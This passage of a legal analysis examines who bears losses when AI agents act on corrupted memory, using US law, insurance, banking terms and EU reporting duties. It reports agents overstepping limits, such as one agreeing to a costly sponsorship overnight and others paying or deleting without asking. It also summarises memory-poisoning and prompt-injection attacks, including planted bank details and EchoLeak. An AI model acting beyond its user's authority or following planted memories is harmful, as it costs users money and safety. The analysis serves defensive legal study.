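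The later complaints use mostly the same legal claims as Raine. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) adds negligent undertaking, the claim that a company took on a protective task and performed it carelessly. That claim could be useful against a vendor that promises to guard an agent's memory but guards it badly.

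Some suits involve physical health, as case 3 does. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a claim that inaccurate medical advice led a man to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports parents' allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept their daughter alive. Both suits concern advice that a person followed, so OpenAI can compare that advice to information in a book. The user in case 3 ate a meal that the agent had ordered and followed no advice.

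State governments have sued too. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had sued the company in June. The October suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. They also mention financial harm, including from poor tax advice, and "rogue" agents that act against the user's intention. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over agents that acted without human control (Platkin LLP, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The groups seek a court order rather than compensation, so a win would not pay anyone whose agent acted on a false memory.

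### Lost money

Under the economic loss rule, a person generally cannot recover financial losses from a defective product through product liability unless the product also injured someone or damaged other property. In 1986, the US Supreme Court applied the rule to ship turbines that had damaged only themselves, limiting the buyers to their contract rights. The usual justification is that buyers and sellers can divide such risks through prices and warranties, and that financial losses can spread almost without limit.

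Courts apply similar limits to negligence claims. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court held in 2019 that local businesses could not recover income they lost because residents moved away, even if the gas company had been careless. Exceptions for fraud and some special relationships vary from state to state.

Financial losses that result from a recognised personal injury may be recoverable along with damages for the injury itself. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), filed for Allan Brooks, alleges that ChatGPT caused a mental health crisis that led to "devastating financial, reputational, and emotional harm". To recover his financial losses on this basis, Brooks would have to prove such an injury. A bookkeeper who has only paid a forged invoice does not have one.

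Users can also sue under state consumer-protection laws. Garcia's claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices survived the motion to dismiss. Such a claim requires a deceptive act or unfair practice, a causal link and actual damages. A user who lost money because an agent changed payment details without asking might rely on such a law if the vendor had advertised that the agent never does this. The case would depend on the false promise, and the user could lose if the vendor had promised nothing so specific.

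### Attackers, careless users and missing proof

A vendor whose agent acted on a memory planted by an attacker will blame the attacker. In tort law, a later act by someone else can break the causal chain if it was not reasonably foreseeable, and courts have traditionally been willing to treat crimes as such acts. OpenAI makes a related argument in a Florida case about a mass shooting at a university, saying that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

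The argument that an attacker's crime excuses the vendor is much less convincing for memory poisoning. Under the American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a lock maker cannot blame the burglar for a lock that opens with a hairpin. After the experiments of 2026, a vendor could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. In some states, though, the jury can assign part of the fault to the absent attacker, which reduces what the vendor pays, a reduction that European claimants do not face.

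Specific warnings weaken the vendor's position further. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit by a woman who says a ChatGPT user stalked her. She alleges that she reported the user and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict the account. If that is true, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the danger. Researchers' reports of memory flaws could have the same effect.

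Most states reduce compensation in proportion to the claimant's own fault. Since 2023, Florida has also generally denied compensation to anyone who bears more than half the fault. A vendor would point to the same lapses by the claimant as in Europe, such as ignoring notices and granting broad permissions.

According to Conway's order, people cannot win a claim under Florida law that a product's warning was inadequate if they did not read the warning or already knew the risk. A user who skipped the vendor's page about memory errors may therefore lose the warning claim but still have a good design claim.

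The claimant has to prove that the defect probably caused the harm, without the presumptions that the European directive provides. American procedure partly makes up for this. Once a case survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand documents from the other and question its employees under oath. This could uncover old copies of an agent's memory, test results and internal messages about an update.

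Discovery cannot recover what the vendor has already deleted. The duty to preserve evidence normally begins when a lawsuit becomes reasonably foreseeable, so routine overwriting before then is usually lawful. In federal court, a judge may tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party intended to keep them from its opponent. An injured user should therefore write to the vendor at once and ask it to preserve the memory, its earlier versions and the logs.

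### New statutes and the dispute over state law

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, it bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A vendor in California therefore cannot avoid liability just by showing that no employee chose a false entry or ordered a payment.

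AB 316 removes only the defense that the AI acted on its own. Claimants must still prove a defect or carelessness, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. The law also covers businesses that use agents. If the agent in case 1 had paid out money belonging to one of the firm's clients, the firm could not use that defense against a claim by the client.

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers for defective design or failure to warn. Businesses that deploy AI could be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that waive users' rights, and would let states keep stronger protections.

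People harmed by corrupted memory would benefit mainly from no longer having to argue over whether an agent is a product or a service. Claimants would still have to show what the vendor should have done differently and that this would have prevented the harm. For the firm in case 1, the definition of harm matters more than classification as a product, because the economic loss rule would block its claim unless the definition includes purely financial losses.

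Other federal proposals would limit what states can do. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome. It also recommended barring states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

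A statute with that last provision could help vendors in memory poisoning cases, since planting a false memory to steal money is unlawful conduct by a third party. Much would depend on the wording, because compensation in a private lawsuit may not count as a penalty, and a vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model may not count as a developer. The provision would not apply to false inferences or faulty updates, which involve no third party.

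An executive order cannot by itself repeal state liability law, and the October and November 2026 lawsuits show that states and private groups still rely on that law. General product liability rules are harder to challenge than AB 316 because they apply to products such as ladders and cars as well as to AI.

### The three cases under American law

The firm in case 1 would probably lose a product liability claim, as it would in Europe. It has good evidence of a safer design and a good answer to the argument about the attacker's crime, but its €18,000 loss was purely financial. Its lawyer would have to rely on the contract or on a false statement by the vendor.

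In case 2, the consumer has to show that the lost photos are property and that they are separate from the defective product. Showing that they are separate is fairly easy if the archive was on the consumer's own computer before the consumer started using the agent. Whether the photos count as property is uncertain. In insurance disputes, an Arizona federal court treated the loss of data as physical damage in 2000, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data are not tangible property. Even a consumer who wins might receive little, because courts usually award market value and family photos have almost none.

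Case 3 avoids these problems because the user suffered a physical injury. American design-defect law is also most useful to a claimant in this case.

### Arguing case 3

The user's lawyer should argue narrowly that the vendor designed its updates so that they could silently delete a fact on which someone's physical safety depended, and then let the agent keep ordering food as before. If the lawyer complained only that the agent's memory is unreliable, the vendor could reply that no memory is fully reliable.

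Under the alternative design, the software would copy, before an update, the entries that users had marked as allergies or medical needs. After the update, it would check that those entries were still there and, if one was missing, ask the user before placing another food order. The vendor would not have to judge whether any memory was true. The added burden would be storing the copy and asking the few affected users one question.

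The lawyer could show that this is feasible by pointing to Anthropic, which kept users' old memories available for export during its 2026 redesign. Any advertisement that encouraged people to store allergies would help prove that the vendor foresaw this use. In California, the lawyer would also invoke the consumer-expectation test, which requires no proof of an alternative design and which a jury could easily apply to a meal with nuts.

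If the old memory no longer exists, the claimant can use circumstantial evidence. Under the Restatement, a jury may infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. The order history would support that inference, as it would in Europe, especially if other users lost entries on the same day.

The vendor would first dispute, on the facts, that its design caused the injury. The user may never have stored the allergy as a lasting memory, and the earlier meals may have been free of nuts by chance or because the user mentioned the allergy each time. The model may also have received the entry and ignored it, in which case checking for lost entries would not have prevented the injury. The restaurant may have left nuts off its list of ingredients.

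The vendor would then challenge the alternative design. The published experiments do not cover this kind of failure, so the claimant's expert would have to build and test the proposed check for the trial. Software also has to recognise which notes are vital, which is easy for "allergic to nuts" but not for a remark that satay once put the user in hospital. Keeping extra copies of health information creates a privacy risk, and some users will have asked the vendor to delete this kind of data.

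Finally, the vendor would argue that adults with a serious allergy know they must check their food, whoever orders it. This is probably its most effective argument with a jury. In a state that divides fault, it probably would not defeat the claim completely, but it could reduce the compensation considerably. In Florida, it could end the claim if the jury assigned the user more than half the fault.

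On these facts, the claim seems strong enough to reach a jury if the user can show that the allergy was in memory before the update. The proposed check is cheap, and the vendor alone decided when and how to run the update. Without an old copy of the memory or a pattern of similar losses among other users, the user would have difficulty ruling out the vendor's other explanations, and a judge might end the case before trial.

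## How contracts, agency law and insurance divide the loss

The firm in case 1 has no product liability claim for its €18,000 loss in Europe and probably none in the United States. Whether the firm recovers any of that money depends mainly on its contracts and insurance. Contracts also matter in cases 2 and 3, although in Europe they cannot exclude the vendor's strict liability to an injured consumer.

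### What vendors promise

At the start of 2026, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google left users with most of any loss. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to consumers "as is" and limited its total liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever was larger. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments. In its general terms for American users, Google promised reasonable skill and care and limited its liability to $200 or twelve months' fees.

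Anthropic's terms covered an agent's actions as well as its written output. Anthropic warned that the actions might contain errors or differ from what the user intended, and told users not to rely on them without checking. Users can follow that advice with a draft letter, but an agent that pays a bill from memory has acted before the user can check, unless the product pauses for approval.

Contracts with business customers typically limited the vendor's liability to twelve months' fees. If the firm in case 1 pays €100 a month for its bookkeeping agent, the vendor owes it at most €1,200, about 7% of the loss.

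Business contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against claims that the service infringed copyright or other intellectual property. A supplier whose money went to a fraudster has no such claim, so this promise doesn't help the firm. OpenAI's general terms also required businesses to cover OpenAI's losses from outsiders' claims over their use of the service, so a deployer could have to pay for a claim that its own customer brought against the vendor.

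Courts don't enforce every clause that limits liability. California law does not let a company limit its liability for wilful injury or fraud, and the state's Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that this applies to caps on damages as well as complete exclusions. German courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses, and generally refuse to enforce a clause that limits liability for gross negligence. A vendor that ignored a working demonstration of memory poisoning for months might therefore lose the protection of its cap in Germany. In California, the customer would need evidence of something close to intent to overcome the cap.

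### Banks and other companies' agents

Banks have started to write terms about agents that they do not supply or control. In October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or act on them. A spokesperson told Hong (2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*) that the bank blocks agents it detects using customers' passwords but supports data sharing that customers authorise through approved providers.

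JPMorgan announced that customers are responsible for what an outside agent does with their accounts. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Bank of America, Citi, PNC and Citizens have similar policies, and that the banks will not reverse an agent's transactions even if they were mistakes. Citi's terms make the customer responsible even when criminals hack the agent. The terms exempt Citi's own agents, so whether a customer bears the loss from a mistake can depend on whose software made it.

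Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises terms that took effect on 24 November, under which requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". This extends a rule in the May 2026 version of the bank's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which made customers responsible, unless the law prohibited it, for everything their human delegates did, including transactions "you did not want or intend".

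US law may prohibit some contract terms that shift losses to consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its Regulation E limit a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, and a contract cannot waive the consumer's rights under the Act. But if a consumer gives someone the account password, that person's transfers generally count as authorised, even if they exceed the consumer's instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them. Beliūnas (2026), in *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, argues that sharing a password therefore transfers liability to the customer. Earlier in the year, the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw (2026) had warned instead that banks could unwittingly underwrite agents' mistakes.

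Both are plausible because the rule refers to a person, and nobody has settled whether giving a password to software counts as giving it to a person. If it does, a consumer whose agent makes a payment because of a poisoned memory will probably bear the loss, since the agent used access the consumer gave it. Citi's clause on hacking looks weaker, because a criminal who steals the password from the agent's vendor never received it from the customer, and a transfer by that criminal is unauthorised in the ordinary sense. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' liability policies on agents are unfair to customers.

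None of this protects the firm in case 1, because the Act covers only consumers' accounts.

### When a business answers for its agent

In law, an agent is a person who can act for someone else, called the principal, and bind them. Software is not a person, so American law generally treats an AI agent as its user's instrument. The user is often still bound, because a business cannot escape a commitment by pointing out that a program made it.

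Air Canada tried a version of this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares and was told that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the site gave Air Canada's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. The airline refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024, it found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another. It awarded C$650.88 in damages.

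A deployer whose support agent remembers an outdated refund policy would be in much the same position, and its customer would be even less able to detect the mistake. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it settles only the dispute between the deployer and its customer. To recover from the vendor, the deployer needs a claim under their contract, where the cap applies.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a software vendor. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let the main claims proceed because American anti-discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and employers had allegedly delegated their traditional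 task of rejecting candidates to Workday. In May 2025, Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Both rulings came early in the case, and neither found that Workday had discriminated.

*Mobley* may apply to memory errors as well as biased models. If a hiring agent wrongly records that a candidate can't work full days because of an illness, and then rejects them on that basis for one employer after another, both the vendor and each employer could face claims. But the ruling rests on the wording of discrimination statutes, and general negligence law has no equivalent rule that makes a vendor liable for the tasks its customers delegate to its software.

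The limits of the user's responsibility are less clear. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent negotiated overnight and agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay and, after the organisers threatened to bar him, paid nearly €4,000 to attend. If the dispute had gone to court, much would have depended on apparent authority, which binds a principal when their own conduct gives the other side good reason to believe the agent may make the deal. Giving an agent an email account and leaving it to negotiate could create that impression.

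### Orders and payments made by mistake

American contract law has had rules for "electronic agents" since 1999, when a body of state-appointed lawyers drafted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Nearly every state has adopted it. Under the Act, programs can form a contract even if no human knew about or reviewed the deal, and the contract binds the person who used the program. A federal statute from 2000 has a similar rule, but it applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

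The Act has a rule for mistakes made by a human dealing with someone else's program. A person who orders 100 copies of a book instead of 10, for example, can cancel if the program gave no chance to correct the error, provided they report it promptly and have not benefited from the goods. The rule does not protect a user whose own agent orders 100 copies because of a false memory.

That user has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A court may release a party who was mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal if the other side knew or had reason to know of the error, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A household that ordered 100 identical winter coats might be released, but one that ordered the wrong printer cartridge would not, because nothing about that order would alert the seller.

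Consumers have more scope to contest purchases made by card. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, and this arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeded its instructions. The consumer can still dispute the charge if they did not accept the goods or the goods did not arrive as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss instead of the bank.

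The firm in case 1 paid by bank transfer. For American business accounts, the Uniform Commercial Code generally lets the bank treat a payment order as the customer's own if the customer authorised it, or if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. The firm had authorised its agent to pay suppliers, so the order was authorised even though its contents were wrong. The bank may also pay by account number alone, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

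European banks have to do more. Since October 2025, those in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer and warn the customer if they don't match. A bank may have to refund the money if it skips the check, but generally not if it gives the warning. In case 1, the warning might have gone to the agent. If the agent had dismissed it because the account number matched the one in its memory, the firm would have a strong argument that the vendor had been careless.

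If the €18,000 was for goods that arrived, the supplier can also demand payment, even though the firm has already paid the thief. American courts have sometimes asked which business was in the better position to prevent the fraud. A federal appeals court did so in 2018, in a case where a car dealer had paid more than $700,000 to a thief who had broken into another dealer's email account. It sent the case back for a trial on how each side had contributed. The firm might therefore share the loss with its supplier if the forged invoice came from the supplier's hacked account, but its position is weaker if the invoice came from an unknown address.

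### Proposals for dividing the fault

Yao proposes to sort these disputes by how the user and the agent were working together at the harmful step. A court would use the log to answer four questions. Did a human set the general goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent fail to ask before doing something irreversible, legally consequential, outside the user's ordinary environment or harmful to outsiders?

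Familiar legal doctrines then apply. If the agent chose a bad method for a goal the user had set, as in Davos, Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor. The client specifies the result but is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so liability should move to the developer or deployer that gave the agent too much freedom. If a human followed the agent's advice, the rules on professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation apply, and the outcome depends largely on whether the product disclosed its uncertainty and sources. If the agent pursued an aim nobody had given it, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", who has left the job for their own purposes. The user is then no longer responsible, and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

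The contractor comparison is imperfect. The law releases clients partly because a human contractor can be sued and can carry insurance. An agent can do neither, and the developer that Yao puts in its place has usually capped its liability by contract. The contractor doctrine also mainly protects clients against claims by outsiders, whereas the firm in case 1 lost its own money. The economic loss rule still applies even if the developer's fault is called a design defect.

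The sorting questions lead to a sensible answer in cases 1 and 2. Paying a supplier and freeing up disk space were the users' own goals, but the agent took a serious step without asking. Yao would require the agent to describe any such step and get confirmation first, which is close to the rule Motwani tested for payments. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode would bear more of the fault, though not all of it.

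The questions work badly in case 3 because ordering dinner is a routine action within the agent's permissions and doesn't look irreversible or legally important. The fault lay in a background update, outside any exchange between the user and the agent. Yao also calls for periodic checks that the agent is still following the user's goals, especially in sensitive areas, but such a check would compare the order with a memory that no longer contains the allergy.

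Every part of this proposal depends on a complete, timestamped log. In case 1, a log of the payment session would show the agent paying a known supplier at the account number it had on file. The agent departed from the firm's wishes three weeks earlier, when it stored that number, so the log has to follow each memory across sessions. Deng and colleagues found that even a full log may not settle the matter.

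Yao proposes that whoever controls the logging should have to keep tamper-evident records, and that a court could draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof if those records are missing or selective. This goes well beyond the rule on lost records in American federal courts. It would help injured users more than the choice between the independent-contractor and frolic doctrines would, because it gives vendors a reason to keep the evidence before anyone sues.

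Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or foresaw, but software has no mind in the legal sense. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) therefore propose that courts examine three observable features: how the system pursues goals, as a stand-in for intent; how it predicts outcomes, as a stand-in for foresight; and its safety design, as a stand-in for reasonable care. They then use a causal graph to link these features to the developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users who shaped them, without making the AI itself a defendant.

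Examining the safety design is the most useful way to trace responsibility for corrupted memory. In all three invented cases the agent was pursuing the user's goal, so asking about its aims reveals little. Asking whether it marked the source of the account number, or checked for a backup before deleting the photos, leads directly to the company that left the safeguard out. The graph could also show a memory supplier or a maintenance model that a court would overlook if it considered only the user and the vendor. But the graph only organises existing evidence, so a court drawing one for case 3 would still need the missing copy of the old memory.

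Mukherjee and Chang also cite a Roman rule under which a master who gave a slave a fund to trade with was liable for the slave's deals only up to the value of the fund, unless the master had ordered the deal. A spending cap on an agent could similarly set a limit on liability that both the user and the people dealing with the agent can know in advance.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff argued in 1972 that strict liability should fall on the party best placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Yao cites them to support holding developers liable when an agent drifts from its user's goals. When an agent's memory is corrupted, which party is best placed depends on what corrupted it.

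When an outsider plants a false account number, the vendor is best placed to show the firm that the number has changed and came from an email. Once the firm knows about the change, it can most easily find out whether it is genuine, by phoning the supplier. The vendor should therefore bear the loss if the agent paid without asking, and the firm should bear much of it if the agent asked clearly and the bookkeeper approved without checking. Businesses that plant advertising in assistants' memories could avoid the harm simply by stopping.

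False inferences are hard to screen out before they are stored. It is easier to check them later, when the agent is about to do something permanent. In case 2, the consumer could have kept a second copy, a reasonable habit because disks also fail, but the vendor can build a single check for the backup that covers every user.

The user and the vendor share responsibility more evenly when a memory is out of date. Only the user knows that they have changed jobs or broken a leg, so unless they mention it, the vendor can do little except ask from time to time whether old notes still hold. If they did mention it and the software kept the old note, the vendor is again the one who could more easily have prevented the loss.

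Faulty updates are the clearest cause, because the vendor controls the whole process and the user may not know an update took place.

The model developer will seldom be the best choice to bear the loss unless it is also the vendor, because someone else decides what the agent stores and what it may do. Banks can prevent only the last step, when money leaves the account. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account and is limiting agents until it has worked out who is liable for their payments. Hong reports that Scalable Capital, a German bank, let ChatGPT, Claude and Grok prepare trades that users had to approve, but did not let them make payments or withdraw money.

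On this argument, JPMorgan has a fair reason not to insure agents it did not choose and cannot inspect. The argument also supports Citi's exemption for its own agents, because Citi controls them. It does little to justify making customers pay when criminals hack a third-party agent, because customers can choose an agent but cannot secure the vendor's servers.

The main obstacle is the liability cap. A vendor that can lose at most €1,200 on an €18,000 payment has little financial reason to add a safeguard that some customers will find annoying, even when the vendor could prevent the loss most cheaply. Vendors have a good argument against unlimited liability, since the price of a €100 subscription would have to cover every payment any customer might make, and small users would subsidise firms that move millions. But this argument only weakly supports a cap based on fees. A cap that rose with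 the payment limit the vendor allows its agent would match the risk better, and would let customers choose a low limit and a low price.

### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurance could cover the losses that contracts leave with users, but some insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wordings many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. A separate exclusion applies to policies that cover harm from a company's products. If the vendor in case 3 had a policy with such an exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the allergic reaction.

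W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a wider "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional mistakes. It excludes claims based on anyone's actual or alleged use of AI. A bookkeeper who had an agent do the work would have little professional cover under that wording. Each insurer can choose whether to include these clauses, so a deployer has to check its own policy at every renewal.

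Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Armilla, which places policies with insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers cover for legal claims when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. This suits a measurable decline, such as a drop in accuracy after an update, better than a single poisoned memory, which may not change the agent's average performance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard.

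Case 1 would probably fall under a crime policy, and older disputes about forged emails show how much the policy's wording matters. In 2016, the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that a computer fraud policy did not cover an oil company that had changed a supplier's bank details after a fake request and paid criminals about $7 million. In 2018, an appeals court in the Midwest held that a similar policy did cover a toolmaker that had sent about $800,000 to a false supplier account.

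Many insurers now sell separate cover for payments made under deception, usually with a much lower limit. This cover often requires that a criminal misled an employee, but in case 1 the criminal misled software and no employee saw the invoice. The insurer could argue that the condition was not met, although the firm might reply that its agent was doing an employee's job. A firm that lets an agent make payments should ask its insurer to agree in writing beforehand whether deceiving the agent counts.

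Standard general liability policies in the United States don't count electronic data as tangible property, so they would seldom pay for the lost photos in case 2. A vendor's technology liability policy might cover them if it has no AI exclusion. The table assumes the attacker in case 1 has disappeared.

| Case | Who pays first | Whom that party can pursue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forged bank details, €18,000 | The firm | The vendor under the contract, normally up to the cap; its crime insurer, if the policy covers deceived software; the bank, if it skipped a required name check; the supplier, if the forgery came from its hacked account |
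| 2. Deleted family photos | The consumer | In the EU, the vendor under product liability law, mainly for the cost of recovering the files; in the United States, the vendor under the contract up to the cap, with an uncertain product claim |
| 3. Meal with nuts | The user, or a health insurer for the treatment | The vendor under product liability law; the restaurant, if it mislabelled the meal. The vendor can then turn to its memory supplier, if that supplier's software lost the entry, and to its own insurer, unless the policy excludes AI |

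## Duties to report flaws and incidents

The firm in case 1 can claim under its contract or crime policy only once it learns that its agent had stored false bank details. A researcher or another customer may have told the vendor months earlier that outsiders could plant such details. Whether the vendor had to pass this on depends partly on a custom among security researchers and partly on reporting laws, some of which began to apply only in 2026.

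### Coordinated disclosure and the CVE catalogue

Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after the vendor has had time to fix it. The finder sends the vendor's security team a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. The vendor confirms receipt, repeats the steps and rates the danger. If it accepts the report, it prepares a fix and agrees on a publication date with the finder. On that date, the vendor releases the fix with a notice to customers, and the finder publishes the technical details.

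Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and many other finders do the same. The delay avoids showing attackers how to use the flaw while customers are exposed, and the deadline discourages the vendor from leaving it unfixed. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask a coordination centre such as CERT/CC in Pittsburgh to step in, or publish anyway. The custom itself doesn't give customers a right to be told anything.

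Published flaws usually receive a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which the American non-profit MITRE has run since 1999 with US government money. Each entry briefly describes the flaw and lists the affected product and versions. Many large vendors assign the numbers for flaws in their own products. Businesses search the catalogue for flaws in software they use, and in a lawsuit an entry helps establish the date by which a flaw was public.

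### Why memory poisoning fits badly

A vendor first checks whether it can repeat the reported attack, but with a language model the result varies between runs. In tests by Dash and colleagues, planted text changed OpenClaw's later behaviour in about 5% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts are independent, an engineer who tries the attack ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it work, and would need 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A vendor that closes a report after a few failures therefore has little evidence that the attack doesn't work. A useful report has to state how many attempts the finder made and how many succeeded.

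CVE entries also suit hosted agents poorly. An entry identifies the version customers should replace, but users of a hosted agent install nothing and may never learn that the vendor changed the model or the memory software. The CVE catalogue long left out hosted services. In 2024 Microsoft began issuing numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers had nothing to do, and in 2025 it numbered EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers use an email to extract data through its Copilot assistant. Hosted assistants can therefore appear in the catalogue, but their vendors largely decide when. Installed agents are easier to list because their repairs come with version numbers, as Anthropic's did when it fixed the flaw Cisco found in Claude Code.

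Vendors may also decide that a report isn't about security, as OpenAI did when it filed Rehberger's first report under model safety. A safety report may lead to better training without producing a CVE number, a repair date or a notice to customers. When a stranger's document can write to memory without the user's approval, the flaw is in the software around the model, and the vendor can describe and fix it like any other software flaw. Separating safety from security makes some sense for misleading text in general, because nobody can patch a model against every misleading sentence, and an entry for each one would swamp the CVE catalogue.

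Two reference lists of security risks now include the poisoning of an agent's memory. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists it as a subtype of context poisoning (AML.T0080). OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" (ASI06) in the top ten for AI agents it released in December 2025. The lists describe kinds of attack but don't record which products were vulnerable or when, and they don't oblige vendors to report anything. A claimant can still use them to show that the danger had been publicly identified before the loss, at least if an outsider planted the memory.

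### The Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) has required manufacturers of "products with digital elements" to report two kinds of event. The term means software or hardware that connects to a device or network.

One trigger for the reporting duty is an actively exploited vulnerability. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, so a vendor cannot escape the duty by calling the weakness a safety issue. But there must also be reliable evidence that a malicious actor exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. Researchers who attack their own accounts do not meet that test, so a report like Rehberger's or Tenable's would not by itself trigger the duty. It is unclear whether companies that hide "remember us" prompts behind summary buttons meet it, since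 a court might not regard pushy advertising as malicious.

The manufacturer must also report severe incidents, which include events that harm, or could harm, the product's ability to protect the integrity or availability of sensitive or important data. The first report must state whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious act, which implies that accidents can also qualify.

For both kinds of event, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the fuller notification. The manufacturer submits all of these through a single online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *CRA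 Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), organisations that support open-source products must also report, to the extent that they take part in development. This could apply to a foundation behind an open-source agent.

In case 1, the forged invoice counts as an exploited vulnerability once the firm shows the vendor what happened. Case 3 is arguably a severe incident, because an update that erases allergies makes important data unavailable. The vendor would answer that losing one entry in one account is an ordinary bug, but that argument weakens with each additional user who lost data. Case 2 would be hard to call a security incident, because the agent drew the wrong conclusion by itself.

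### When the clock starts

The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware, and that moment is easy to dispute. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, reports that "aware" has the same meaning as in the EU's guidelines on personal data breaches. Those guidelines treat an organisation as aware when it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised data, and allow a short investigation first. A vendor could be honestly uncertain for some time about a fault that appears in one run out of twenty.

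A customer complaint or a press report can also start the vendor's reporting period, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, so the vendor cannot simply wait for its own engineers to find the problem. A user who finds a planted memory should therefore send the vendor a dated complaint with a copy of the entry and of the document it came from. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also lets anyone report a flaw or incident to a computer security incident response team (CSIRT). If the report concerns active exploitation or a severe incident, the CSIRT must inform the manufacturer without undue delay, which makes it hard for the manufacturer to deny knowing about the problem.

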